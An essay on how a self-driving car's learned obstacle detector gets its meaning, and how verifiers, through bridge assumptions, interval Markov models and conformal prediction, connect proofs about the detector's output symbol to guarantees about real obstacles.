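A symbol's role in the car includes both what causes it and what the controller does with it, and many philosophers think that this use helps to determine content. We can't learn how the controller uses a signal from a log of firings alone. The temperature of the brake discs also correlates with obstacles, but the car doesn't brake if a mechanic heats the discs with a blowtorch. The car does brake if she overwrites the network's output with a 1 on a clear road, and it drives on if she overwrites the output with a 0 in front of a lorry.

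Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, extend this kind of test to states inside a network. They treat both the network and a proposed explanation of it as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from others, and in the simplest case an intervention replaces a rule with a fixed value. Let L be the network and H the simpler explanation. The explanation fits if, for every permitted intervention i on the network,

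τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i)).

τ translates states of the network into states of the explanation, and ω does the same for interventions. Changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as making the corresponding change in the explanation.

An interchange intervention can test the claim that the detector works out separately whether something stands up from the road surface and whether anything is in the car's lane, and fires if both are true. The test uses two photographs that don't make the network fire, one of a crate on the verge and one of a faint shadow across the lane. The experimenter runs the network on the crate photograph, but sets the state that supposedly stands for "in the lane" to the value it had for the shadow. If the claim is right, the network should now fire. If the state merely correlates with lane position and the network doesn't use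 it, it still won't fire.

The state is seldom a single artificial neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. The proposed explanation was that the network compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match these steps to groups of units, but they found a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which amounts to describing the same activity along different axes. The more freedom researchers have in choosing such descriptions, the more computations, and therefore contents, they can find in a network. The result therefore depends on which descriptions count as reasonable.

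### Preferring the less accurate explanation

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property. It must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose the network fires at a hard shadow because the state for "stands up from the road" took the value it normally takes for crates. We would naturally say that the state misrepresented the shadow. But a rival explanation, which replaces "stands up from the road" with "stands up from the road or is one of these shadows", fits the network's behaviour exactly and implies that the state was correct. The disjunction problem therefore recurs as a choice between two descriptions of a computation.

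Geiger and colleagues accept this and conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on being able to prefer a less accurate explanation to a more accurate one. They mention two possible reasons for such a preference. The larger system might treat the response as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the simpler computation a kind of ideal that the network moves towards. Or simpler explanations might generally be better at predicting what a network will do next.

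Neither correction nor simplicity clearly favours "obstacle". The car makes no corrections on the road. Its manufacturer may retrain the network, but will correct only what the manufacturer already regards as errors. The rule "fires at obstacles and nothing else" fails to match the network's output in 210 frames of the log (160 false alarms and 50 misses), while "fires at obstacles and bags" fails to match it in only 190. "Fires at solid objects" picks out the same frames of the log as the second rule and is as simple as the first. Simplicity and accuracy together therefore favour "object", which would make the 60 firings at bags correct.

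Geiger and colleagues also assume that a network's inputs and outputs already have contents, and ask how the states in between get theirs. Since "obstacle_ahead" is the network's output, their account assumes its meaning rather than explaining it. One could treat the whole car as the system, so that the symbol lies between the camera and the brakes, but then the pixels and the brake command would need contents first. It is easiest to take the output's meaning from the engineers and use interventions to interpret the internal states that produce it.

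### Why theorists add history

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) divides the principles behind most theories of content into those about information (what causes a state) and those about use (what the state causes). He reports a widespread belief that neither kind is enough. Information-based principles seem to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use-based principles handle these concepts better but often leave the content indeterminate.

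Braking is a sensible response to a lorry, a red light or a hole in the road, so the brake controller's response doesn't show that the symbol means "obstacle" rather than "hole", or simply "brake now". More detailed annotation wouldn't help if annotators sorted objects into 20 classes and the engineers then merged the classes into a single 0 or 1, because the controller still couldn't brake more gently for cardboard than for a person.

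It is natural to combine the two principles, as in an experiment Chalmers describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained classifiers to read the positions of the pieces from the network's activity. Such correlations are easy to find, so the researchers also replaced the pattern of activity for a black piece on a certain square with the pattern for a white one. The network then chose moves that better suited the altered board. For the detector, a similar combination would rule out red lights if they don't trigger the symbol, and disc temperature because it doesn't control the brakes. But shadows and bags pass both tests, because they trigger the symbol and the symbol then brakes the car.

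In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give this failure to account for error as a main reason for adding history to a theory of content. As in Dretske's later work, a state's history gives it a function that it can fail to perform. For example, evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system because they responded to edges, so one that fires when no edge is present is in error. Errors can even be routine, as when prey keep reacting to predators that aren't there.

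History also makes the annotators' role in the detector's content look less damaging. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss large language models, which are connected to the world largely through text that people wrote. They point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only through others, yet can think about it. So a state can get its content from other people without needing anyone to interpret it now. If this is right, the labels might have given "obstacle_ahead" a content that it would keep even if everyone lost the documentation.

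Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is to predict the next piece of text, from ultimate functions such as describing the world correctly. They think a model can acquire an ultimate function when people rate its answers for truthfulness and further training favours the highly rated ones. The detector's proximate function is to match labels. Whether it also has the function of reporting obstacles seems to depend on why people wanted it to match those labels, which is again a matter of the engineers' purpose. Perhaps a defender of the historical theory can accept this, since the purpose is now part of the symbol's history, but that brings the theory closer to the deflationary reply than it first appeared.

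Historical theories have their own problem, which Landau and Keren illustrate with Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a human being created by accident in a lightning strike. If a file of random numbers happened to match the detector's weights, a copy running on that file in the same car would fire at the same frames. But on a strictly historical theory, the copy's symbol would mean nothing, and its firing at the shadow would not be an error. Landau and Keren report Shea's answer, which is that Swampman has no settled content at first but can acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. A network with frozen weights can't learn this way. The problem doesn't arise on the deflationary view, because the copy's symbol means "obstacle" as soon as the engineers install it as an obstacle detector.

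### Whether the detector needs any other content

Alfred would say that the car doesn't need even this much meaning. Cappelen and Dever consider a pedestrian detector whose beep may be no more than a "causal prod" that makes the driver brake whether or not it means anything. A brake controller fits Alfred's view even better, because it can't wonder whether a 1 is true. The people who count the car's false alarms and decide whether to recall it do need a standard of correctness, but the assigned meaning provides one. Even if the best theory of underived content implied that the symbol means "obstacle or bag", a manufacturer would be unlikely to remove the 60 firings at bags from its list of faults.

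The case for underived content is stronger inside the network, where nobody has assigned meanings. An engineer may want to know whether the detector misrepresents certain shadows as things that stand up from the road, or responds to any dark edge. In the second case, she should also expect trouble with fresh tar and skid marks. Chalmers would let her say that the network's states represent such things without crediting it with a mind, since he thinks even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. But she could probably make the same predictions by listing what triggers each state and what happens when she changes it. A philosopher who wants to know how anything can represent at all still needs a theory of underived content. For the engineer, the theory would be useful mainly for summarising what she had already found by experiment.

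The output keeps its assigned meaning whatever she finds, but that meaning doesn't guarantee how the network behaves. The engineers wrote that a 1 stands for an obstacle, so a 0 is an error when there is an obstacle in the car's path. The network still made this error in 50 frames out of 1,000 in the log.

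## A braking rule proved over the symbol

A verifier can guarantee something about how a car behaves, though the guarantee may not be about obstacles. Suppose one has proved, for the brake controller, that whenever "obstacle_ahead" occurs, the car brakes. This is a realistic thing to prove, because the controller can be a short program with a single input. In logical notation, the rule is

∀t (S(t) → B(t)).

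Here t is a frame, S(t) means that the detector fires in that frame, and B(t) means that the car brakes in it. The sign ∀ means "for every", so the rule covers every frame the car will ever process, not only the 10,000 in the example log. The arrow means "if … then", but S(t) → B(t) is false only if the detector fires and the car doesn't brake. It is true in every frame where the detector doesn't fire, so a car whose detector never fired would obey the rule.

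The rule contains the symbol's name but makes no use of its meaning. S(t) concerns an event in the car's computer, namely that a certain variable has the value 1. In English it is easy to slip from "whenever 'obstacle_ahead' occurs" to "whenever there is an obstacle ahead", but this step needs another premise. Let O(t) mean that there is an obstacle in frame t. The premise is

∀t (O(t) → S(t)),

or "every obstacle triggers the symbol". This is a bridge assumption, an unproved premise linking the detector symbol to the state of the world. Together with the proved rule, it implies that the car brakes for every obstacle. In the example log, it is false in 50 frames.

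A theory of content can't supply this premise, because settling what the detector's output means doesn't guarantee how the network behaves. The theories of Dretske, Fodor and their successors were meant to allow for error, so they can hardly imply that the detector makes none.

### What goes into a verifier

One might hope that a verifier could prove the bridge assumption too. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the form in which verifiers usually accept a property. It consists of a condition P on the network's input and a condition Q on its output, and the verifier has to decide whether

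for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

Here f is the network, x is a list of numbers, and ⇒ means "if … then". The tool searches for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q, and proves the property by showing that no such input exists.

For the bridge assumption, f would be the detector and Q would be "the score is above 0.5". P is difficult to write because it would have to express "x is an image of a road with an obstacle on it" in terms of pixel values. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) discusses the same difficulty for the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign comes into view. The formula would have to cover the position, shape, angle and colour of all possible stop signs. Anyone who could write it could use it to detect stop signs and wouldn't need a neural network.

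The usual language for such properties is VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives it a formal grammar and semantics. A query declares the network's inputs and outputs as arrays of numbers, then sets conditions on individual entries, such as that a certain output is at most 0.5. Whoever writes the query chooses the variable names, which needn't match those in the network's file. An engineer could call the detector's output "obstacle_ahead" or "Y" and get the same answer, because the query constrains only the mathematical function that the network computes.

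Sometimes the input numbers have an obvious meaning. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, concerns networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. Their five inputs are measurements such as the distance to another aircraft and the speeds of both. One property in the benchmark, as Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, is that the network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can write that condition as a range for each of the five inputs. A proof would still be about measured distances, so it would have to assume that the instruments are accurate, but engineers know how to state and test a tolerance for a distance sensor. By contrast, the brightness of a pixel doesn't measure whether there is an obstacle.

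For images, people therefore tend to prove that small changes make no difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a traffic-sign benchmark with 45 properties to check, covering three networks, three photographs for each network, and five limits on how far the pixel values may change. Another benchmark uses a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector. Its property holds if, after any permitted change to the image, at least one box the network draws still has the right object in it, with enough confidence.

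Such a proof covers a vast number of pixel arrays, but all of them are close to one photograph. A proof for a photograph of a crate doesn't cover the same crate seen from two metres further left. Robustness also doesn't require the original classification to be right. Xie and colleagues' definition requires only that every image close enough to the chosen one get the same classification. A detector that wrongly fires at a photograph of a shadow can meet this condition by also firing at every slightly altered version of the photograph.

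Ideally, P would pick out the images that the network will receive in use, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the data manifold. Usually nobody has a precise definition of it, so engineers use small regions around the training images instead. A region is then connected to obstacles only because somebody chose or labelled the image at its centre.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, offer an example with larger regions. They wanted to prove that a network steers left for every image in a set of left-turn images. They collected pictures from a driving simulator, recorded the steering action for each, and trained another network to compress each picture into a shorter list of numbers. They then grouped the compressed pictures by action and drew a boundary around each group. The verifier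 checks every point within a boundary, which covers much more than the pictures they collected. But a region counts as the "left turn" region because of the steering action that went with its pictures, and the verifier does not check this.

### Stating the bridge assumption

Some proofs make the bridge assumption explicit. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, consider a car on a straight road 6 units wide, in a changing crosswind. A sensor reports how far the car is from the centre line, and a small neural network uses the latest two reports to correct the car's sideways speed. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind never shifts by more than 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

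The condition on the sensor is the bridge assumption. A car on the road is at most 3 units from the centre, so a sensor that meets this condition reports at most 3.25. The verifier proves that the network's output stays within a certain bound for all reports in this range. A separate proof, written in a proof-checking program, shows that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. The network takes rescaled inputs, so the verifier's query has limits of 0.09375 and 0.90625, with no reference to roads or units of length. If the sensor could be off by 0.5, it might report 3.4. The verifier's result would still be correct, but it wouldn't cover that report, and the argument that the car stays on the road would fail.

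A similar premise is hard to find for the obstacle detector. Its output is 0 or 1, so it can't be slightly off, and the premise that it is never wrong would be false. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method is not currently easy to apply to computer vision, where nobody has a clear definition of a correct answer.

Xie and colleagues get around the missing definition by using a second network. They train a network g to recognise stop signs and then require, for every image x, that

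if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate",

where f is the network that drives the car. The braking rule has the same form, with the detector in place of g. In their experiments, f sorted images into classes and g recognised one class. For ten classes of German traffic sign, their tool proved that f chose the right class whenever g answered "yes". For handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. The images of signs measured only 16 by 16 pixels, and Xie and colleagues believe that this low resolution explains the success.

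Such a proof covers all possible images of the given size, including ones nobody has photographed. But it proves only that f agrees with g. If g outputs "yes" for a red balloon, the car must slow down for the balloon, and if g misses a stop sign covered in snow, the rule doesn't apply. Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, which makes them less likely to share blind spots. They also suggest that regulators could provide standard networks to use as g. This would settle which g to use, but one would still have to assume that g recognises every stop sign.

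Another approach brings the true state into the proof with a perception model. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this model a "perception surrogate". The bridge assumption is then that the model is sufficiently like the real camera.

Even a proof about numbers may need an assumption about the computer in the car. Many verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work that found inputs which violate a supposedly proved property when rounding is included. VNN-LIB 2.0 lets the writer of a query permit a solver to ignore rounding, accepting that the result may be unsound. Rounding hardly matters for a controller whose only input is 0 or 1, but it could matter for the network that computes the score.

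### Three readings of the same rule

Without a bridge assumption, we can only count how often the rule would hold if we replaced the symbol's name with its supposed meaning. The verifier proved that the car brakes in every frame where the detector fires, and for these counts we assume that it brakes in no other frame.

If the symbol means "obstacle", the rule becomes "whenever there is an obstacle, the car brakes", or ∀t (O(t) → B(t)). This is false of the log, because the car does not brake in 50 of the 1,000 frames with an obstacle.

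If the symbol means "obstacle or shadow or bag", the rule becomes

∀t ((O(t) ∨ H(t) ∨ G(t)) → B(t)),

where H(t) means that there is a hard shadow, G(t) that there is a drifting bag, and ∨ means "or". This is a stronger claim, since the car must now brake for every shadow and every bag as well. It fails in 490 frames, of which 50 contain an obstacle, 400 a shadow and 40 a bag.

A firing is true if the content holds when the symbol occurs, and the disjunctive reading is the one on which no firing in the log is false. But the rewritten rule needs the converse, that the symbol occurs whenever the content holds. A wider content makes it easier for a firing to be true, but it also makes the rule's condition harder to meet, because it adds situations in which the symbol must occur.

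The remaining reading is "whatever triggers the detector", which is the image pattern. The rule becomes "whenever the camera produces an array that makes the detector fire, the car brakes". It never fails in the log and, if the proof is right, can't fail in any other. This is the only reading whose bridge assumption is true by definition, but it merely restates the proved rule, which a detector that fired only at pigeons would satisfy equally well.

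### Braking only when the symbol occurs

People also want a car not to brake without a reason. The corresponding rule is the converse of the first,

∀t (B(t) → S(t)),

or "the car brakes only if 'obstacle_ahead' occurs". It is false in a frame where the car brakes without a firing. We have already assumed that nothing else makes the car brake, so the rule holds.

Turning this into a claim about obstacles requires a different bridge assumption, that an obstacle is present whenever the detector fires, or ∀t (S(t) → O(t)). The log contains 160 exceptions. So if the symbol means "obstacle", the claim that the car brakes only for obstacles fails in 160 of the 1,110 frames in which it brakes. On the disjunctive reading, the rule never fails, but only because it allows the car to brake for shadows and bags.

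The table adds two of the other contents from the statistical comparison.

| Reading of "obstacle_ahead" | Frames where the content holds and the car doesn't brake | Frames where the car brakes and the content doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 of 600 | 512 of 1,110 |
| Obstacle | 50 of 1,000 | 160 of 1,110 |
| Obstacle or bag | 90 of 1,100 | 100 of 1,110 |
| Obstacle or shadow or bag | 490 of 1,600 | 0 of 1,110 |
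| Image pattern | 0 of 1,110 | 0 of 1,110 |

Each content in the first four rows includes the one above it, so going down the rows, the car has more things to brake for and fewer ways to brake needlessly. None of the four contents gives zero in both columns. A manufacturer could get close to zero in both by advertising that the car brakes for obstacles, meaning only cars, and that it brakes only for obstacles, meaning shadows and bags too. But the advertisement would then use "obstacle" in two senses.

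### False alarms and misses

A promise to brake for obstacles fails when the detector misses an obstacle, so the extra causes behind the disjunction problem don't undermine it by themselves. If the detector fired at all 500 shadows instead of 100, the car would still fail to brake in only 50 of the frames with an obstacle. If it fired in every frame, the promise would hold perfectly, but the car could not go anywhere.

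A promise not to brake needlessly is the opposite case, because every firing at a shadow breaks it and misses don't. If the detector never fired, the car would never brake needlessly, but it would drive into lorries. So besides asking whether a proof about the symbol tells us anything about obstacles, we have to ask which promise the proof is meant to support, because a detector can be good enough for one and useless for the other.

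Extra causes can still indirectly weaken the promise to brake for obstacles. Suppose drivers complain that the car brakes for shadows, and the engineers raise the detector's threshold, which reduces false alarms from 160 to 40 but increases misses from 50 to 120. The proof about the controller still holds, since it applies whatever makes the detector fire, but the car now fails to brake in 120 of the 1,000 frames with an obstacle.

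### Misses in a row

All these counts are per frame, but a car must brake for many frames to stop. If each frame had an independent 5 per cent chance of a miss, the chance of missing an obstacle in five given frames in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million.

Misses aren't independent, however. The detector misses 12 per cent of obstacles that aren't cars, and an obstacle's kind doesn't change between frames. Even if misses were independent for each kind of obstacle, the chance of five in a row would be about one in 40,000 for these obstacles, and about one in 100,000 for obstacles in general. The true chance is probably much higher, because consecutive frames look almost the same and the network's weights are fixed. If the detector misses a crate at 40 metres, it will probably miss it at 39.

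The totals in the log don't show whether the errors occurred in consecutive frames. Suppose the camera takes 25 frames a second. The 50 misses could belong to 50 different obstacles, each missed for a single frame, which would make little difference to where the car stops. They could also belong to one crate that the detector missed for two seconds, in which time a car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour covers 40 metres. Similarly, the 160 false alarms might be 160 brief touches of the brakes or more than six seconds of continuous braking on an empty road.

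A more useful bridge assumption would therefore be about sequences of frames. Temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, has signs for this, which Parameshwaran and Wang explain. The sign □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so

□(O → ◇S)

means that whenever there is an obstacle, the detector fires then or later. This allows for occasional misses, but it is too weak, because a firing one metre before the crate would satisfy it, as would a firing at something else an hour later.

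Engineers would need to assume a time limit on misses, such as "the detector never misses an obstacle for more than five frames in a row". At 72 kilometres an hour, five frames add 4 metres to the distance the car needs to stop, so engineers could add that to the range at which the detector must detect obstacles. The assumption could be true even with all 50 misses in the log, if they were spread out. A verifier can't prove it from pixel values, for the same reason as before, but engineers could test it on recordings that keep the frames in order. To limit needless braking, they would need a separate assumption about how long a run of false alarms can last.

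## Emergency braking verified with a learned detector

Engineers can measure how often the detector misses obstacles and give the verifier that rate, instead of assuming that the detector fires at every obstacle or never misses one for more than five frames. The verifier then bounds the probability of a crash rather than proving that no crash can happen. Cleaveland and colleagues developed a method of this kind for automatic emergency braking and tried it on YOLO11, a recent YOLO object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA.

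Their loop consists of the true state x, the image y, the detector output z and the braking command. The verifier does not need to model y. It needs only Pr(z = 1 | x), the probability that the detector fires in each true state, which replaces both the camera and the network.

### Intervals instead of probabilities

A Markov chain is a list of states together with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. These probabilities depend only on the current state and not on how the system got there. A Markov decision process also allows choices to which the modeler gives no probability, such as what another driver will do. Cleaveland and colleagues use an interval version, in which the modeler needs to know only a range for each probability:

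lower(x, x′) ≤ Pr(x′ | x) ≤ upper(x, x′).

Suppose a car approaching a stopped lorry has two chances to detect it, one from far away and one from a middle distance. If the detector fires at either point, the car stops in time. If it fires at neither, the car crashes. The probability of a firing is between 0.70 and 0.80 at the far point and between 0.90 and 0.96 at the middle point. (All these numbers are invented.)

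The verifier works backwards from the crash. At the middle point, the highest possible chance of a crash is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. At the far point, it is (1 − 0.70) × 0.10 = 0.03. The lowest possible chance at the far point, using the other ends of the two ranges, is 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008. So the car stops safely with a probability between 0.97 and 0.992. A realistic model has far more states, but probabilistic model checkers do essentially the same calculation.

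### From labelled frames to intervals

Cleaveland and colleagues estimate the ranges from labelled pairs, each a true state and the detector's output in that state. A simple way is to divide the distance to the obstacle into bands and count how often the detector fires in each. If it fires in 920 of 1,000 frames taken between 40 and 50 metres from the obstacle, the estimated rate is 0.92, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.90 to 0.94. With 92 firings in 100 frames, the interval would widen to about 0.85 to 0.96.

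A model with 20 bands needs 20 intervals, each with a 5 per cent chance of missing the true rate. If they err independently, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 64 per cent. Raising the confidence in each interval to 99.75 per cent is enough to give 95 per cent confidence in all 20 together, but it widens the interval for 920 firings in 1,000 to between 0.89 and 0.94.

The detection rate may also vary within a band. Suppose it is 0.99 at 40 metres and 0.85 at 50, with an average of 0.92. The interval then covers the average but neither end. This matters if the frames are spread differently across the band when the car brakes than when the engineers collected the data. A car at constant speed produces the same number of frames for every metre, whereas a braking car produces more per metre as it slows down. The modeler must therefore use bands so narrow that the rate hardly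 changes within them, or widen the intervals to cover the variation.

### Two kinds of probability

A model is conservative if the real system's behaviour is among the behaviours it allows. The true probability of stopping safely then lies within the range that the verifier computes. A model whose intervals all run from 0 to 1 is certainly conservative, but it is uninformative because it doesn't narrow down the probability of a crash.

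Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their method yields a conservative model with high probability, and in the conference version, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), they describe this probability as one that the user specifies. It is not the probability that the car stops. It concerns the data, because an unlucky sample can produce intervals that miss the true rates. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, keep the two probabilities apart with different letters. For a system M and an interval model built from data about it,

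Pr(the model contains M) ≥ 1 − α, and

lowest Pr(safe) in the model ≥ 1 − β.

With α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, for instance, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that the car stops safely in at least 97 per cent of approaches. If she repeated the data collection many times, at least 95 per cent of the resulting models would contain the real system, but she doesn't know whether the model she has is one of them.

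### A synthetic detector and YOLO11

Cleaveland and colleagues evaluated the method with a synthetic perception component and with YOLO11. A synthetic component is useful because its designers know its true detection rates and can compare the model with them. Nobody knows the true rates of a trained network, even in a simulator, so researchers have to estimate them from runs.

For the YOLO11 study, the team collected about 181,000 data points from 500 simulated runs at constant speed, or roughly 360 per run. In 500 runs with braking, the car crashed 330 times, so 34 per cent of the runs were safe, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. A conservative model must therefore allow a safety probability near 34 per cent. The paper plots the model's own estimates but doesn't give the numerical values.

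A car that crashes in two runs out of three is not ready for the road, but its frequent crashes make it a good test of the method. If all 500 runs had ended safely, it would have been hard to tell a crash rate of one in 1,000 from one in 100,000, and a model that greatly underestimated the danger might have looked accurate.

The 181,000 points may provide less evidence than their number suggests, because consecutive frames from one run look very similar. Suppose a distance band contains 20 frames from each run, and the detector fires on all 20 or on none. The 500 runs then yield 10,000 frames but only 500 independent observations. At a rate of 0.92, the correct margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points, but treating all the frames as independent would give about half a point.

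### What the theorem needs from the symbol

The safety property, that the car doesn't hit the obstacle, is a condition on the true state x and doesn't involve z. A rule stated over the symbol, by contrast, needs a bridge assumption before it implies anything about obstacles. In Cleaveland and colleagues' model, a measured frequency takes the place of that assumption. The premise is something like "at this distance, an obstacle triggers the symbol between 90 and 94 per cent of the time", which may well be true, whereas "every obstacle triggers the symbol" is false.

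The theorem therefore doesn't depend on what z means. Whether someone takes "obstacle_ahead" to mean "obstacle", "obstacle or shadow or bag", or something about pixels, they will count the same firings at the same distances, build the same intervals and get the same bound on the probability of a crash. The bound would also be the same if the engineers had swapped the outputs, so that 0 stood for an obstacle, and rewired the controller to brake at 0.

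The model uses only the rate at which the detector fires when a lorry is 40 metres away, so it doesn't matter whether the detector responds to obstacles as such. Suppose the network fires only at the dark strip under a vehicle, and every vehicle in the tests has one. Fodor's conditions might then select the strip as the symbol's content, and a firing at a lorry would be true only because of the strip. The rate is the same whichever part of the scene triggers the detector. The trigger matters when the light changes and the strips disappear, because the measured rates may then no longer hold.

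The model can also include a symbol that has no connection to the road. If a random number generator output 1 for 11.1 per cent of frames, its interval would be close to 0.111 at every distance, and the verifier would correctly compute a low chance of stopping. Dretske required a probability of 1 before a signal could carry information about an obstacle. Here any probability is acceptable, because the verifier uses the frequencies to predict where the car will go, not to assign content to the symbol.

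YOLO11 draws boxes around objects and gives each a class, so the engineers need a rule for turning its output into a 1 (obstacle detected) or a 0. For example, the rule must settle whether a box around a lorry labelled "bus" counts as a detection. The theorem holds under either rule, as long as the car uses the same one on the road as the engineers used when they collected the data. A strict rule will give lower detection rates than a lenient one, and the model will reflect the difference. The rule is a design choice, which the engineers can make without first settling what the network's boxes represent.

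### What counts as an obstacle

The theorem does depend on what "obstacle" means in the description of the true state. This is easy to settle in a simulator, because the program that places a vehicle on the road also has its position. On a real road, a person or another instrument has to determine the state, and what annotators count as an obstacle then affects the model.

The example log shows how much difference this can make. For each way of labelling the state, the table uses the lowest rate in a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated as if the log's frames were independent. The last column gives the corresponding chance that the detector misses in two frames out of two, as in the approach to the lorry.

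| What the state labels count | Detection rate in the log | Lowest rate in the interval | Highest chance of two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars only | 99.7% | 98.8% | 0.01% |
| Obstacles | 95% | 93.5% | 0.4% |
| Obstacles and bags | 91.8% | 90.0% | 1.0% |

Every row has the same symbol and the same images, but the guarantee is about something different in each. A manufacturer that labelled only cars could report a bound about 70 times lower than one that also labelled bags, and both calculations would be correct. To learn whether the car is likely to stop for a fallen branch, a buyer would have to ask what was in front of the test cars, and she wouldn't learn anything more by asking what "obstacle_ahead" means.

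### What the state leaves out

The state in the braking study is built around the distance to a single obstacle. It leaves out the kind of obstacle, how dark the obstacle is against the road, and whether the detector missed it a moment ago. Leaving out a factor is harmless if it doesn't affect the output or if it changes at random from frame to frame. But the kind of obstacle, such as a crate, stays the same for the whole approach, so leaving it out can matter if it affects the output.

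Suppose again that misses are independent for each kind of obstacle. With the log's miss rates for cars and for other obstacles, the chance of two misses in a row is

0.6 × 0.0033² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0058,

or 0.58 per cent. This is higher than the 0.4 per cent in the table, which was supposed to be the worst case. The interval for the average rate is not to blame, since it contains the true average of 95 per cent. The problem is that after one miss the obstacle is probably not a car, so the chance of another miss rises from 5 to 11.5 per cent. A detection rate of 88.5 per cent is well outside the interval that the model uses at every step.

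The engineers could add the kind of obstacle or the detector's previous output to the state, but each addition multiplies the number of intervals and leaves less data for each. Twenty distance bands with two kinds of obstacle and two possible previous outputs need 80 intervals instead of 20. Engineers can't add everything that affects an image, so they have to judge which omissions matter. They can check this judgement by measuring how often one miss follows another in the recordings.

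The model also depends on the conditions under which the engineers collected the data. Peper and colleagues add a step that estimates how likely the system is to still fall within the old intervals in a new environment.

### A shadow on a road that always has an obstacle

In the CARLA study, there is always an obstacle at some distance from the car. The model therefore has no empty road, so it has no false alarms, where the detector fires without an obstacle. The property is also one-sided, like the promise to brake for obstacles, so a detector that fired in every frame would satisfy it.

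A firing caused by a shadow would count as a detection. Suppose a lorry is standing 60 metres ahead, and a tree casts a hard shadow on the road in front of it. In 100 such frames, the lorry sets off the detector in 50 and the shadow sets it off in another 10. Whoever collects the data will record 60 firings at 60 metres, and the model will have a detection rate of 0.6 at that distance.

This is correct for the property being verified. The car would brake in 60 of the 100 frames, and braking because of the shadow also keeps it from hitting the lorry. But the shadows make the detector look better at detecting obstacles than it is. On a road without trees, the rate would fall to 0.5, and the verifier's estimate of the car's chance of stopping would be too high. Philosophers can agree on all of this even if they disagree about whether those ten firings were errors.

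To model needless braking, the engineers would need states without an obstacle. A single firing rate for all of them would not be enough, since shadows are much more common on some roads than on others. Separate states for a hard shadow, a drifting bag and a clear road, each with its own interval, would be better.

A firing at a shadow would then lead from a state with a shadow and no obstacle to one in which the car brakes with nothing in front of it. The engineers could use the verifier to compute the highest probability that this braking lasts more than a second. The calculation would use the upper ends of the intervals, since every firing here makes things worse. It would still not require a theory of content, because the braking is needless on an empty road whether the symbol was false or had the true content "obstacle or shadow or bag".

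The difficulty would be the data. With an obstacle present, the engineers can vary its distance systematically and collect thousands of frames for each distance band. But empty roads can differ in countless ways, and someone would have to decide which differences need a separate state and how often each state occurs.

### Bounding the size of the error

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use measurements differently. Their method is for networks that estimate a quantity, such as a car's position, and it bounds how far the estimate can be from the truth. They write the network's output as

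y = g(x) + v,

where g(x) is the true value of the quantity and v is the error.

Geng and colleagues use a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Its basic form takes the largest error in each of 99 runs and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If another run comes from the same source, its largest error will be no greater than the 95th on the list with a probability of at least 0.95. Because errors tend to be larger in some states than in others, Geng and colleagues divide the possible states into regions and find a separate bound for each. They divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of exceeding a bound among the regions, so that all the bounds hold throughout a run with a probability of at least 0.95. A verifier then computes every position the car could reach if the errors stay within the bounds.

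In one test, a simulated car had to roll back to gain momentum before climbing a hill, while a network estimated its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the sets of positions the car could reach had a total width of 4.36 over 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best version of an earlier method whose bounds vary with time. The bounds held in 95.2 per cent of 2,000 test runs. The calculation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method. In another test, all but the coarsest versions of the method showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that a small racing car with a laser scanner would stay at least 20 centimetres from the walls.

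The method assumes that the dynamics are known and that the runs are drawn independently from one distribution, all with the same controller. Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because the method uses only each run's largest error in a region. Consecutive misses, which are a problem for a Markov model with a sparse state, are therefore not a problem here.

This doesn't help much with the obstacle detector, whose error in any frame is either 0 or 1. A single miss makes the largest error in a run 1, and if more than a few per cent of runs contain a miss, the bound is 1 as well. The verifier then has to allow for a detector that never fires, so it can't show that the car will stop. For a detector with only two outputs, the frequency of errors is more useful to know than their size.

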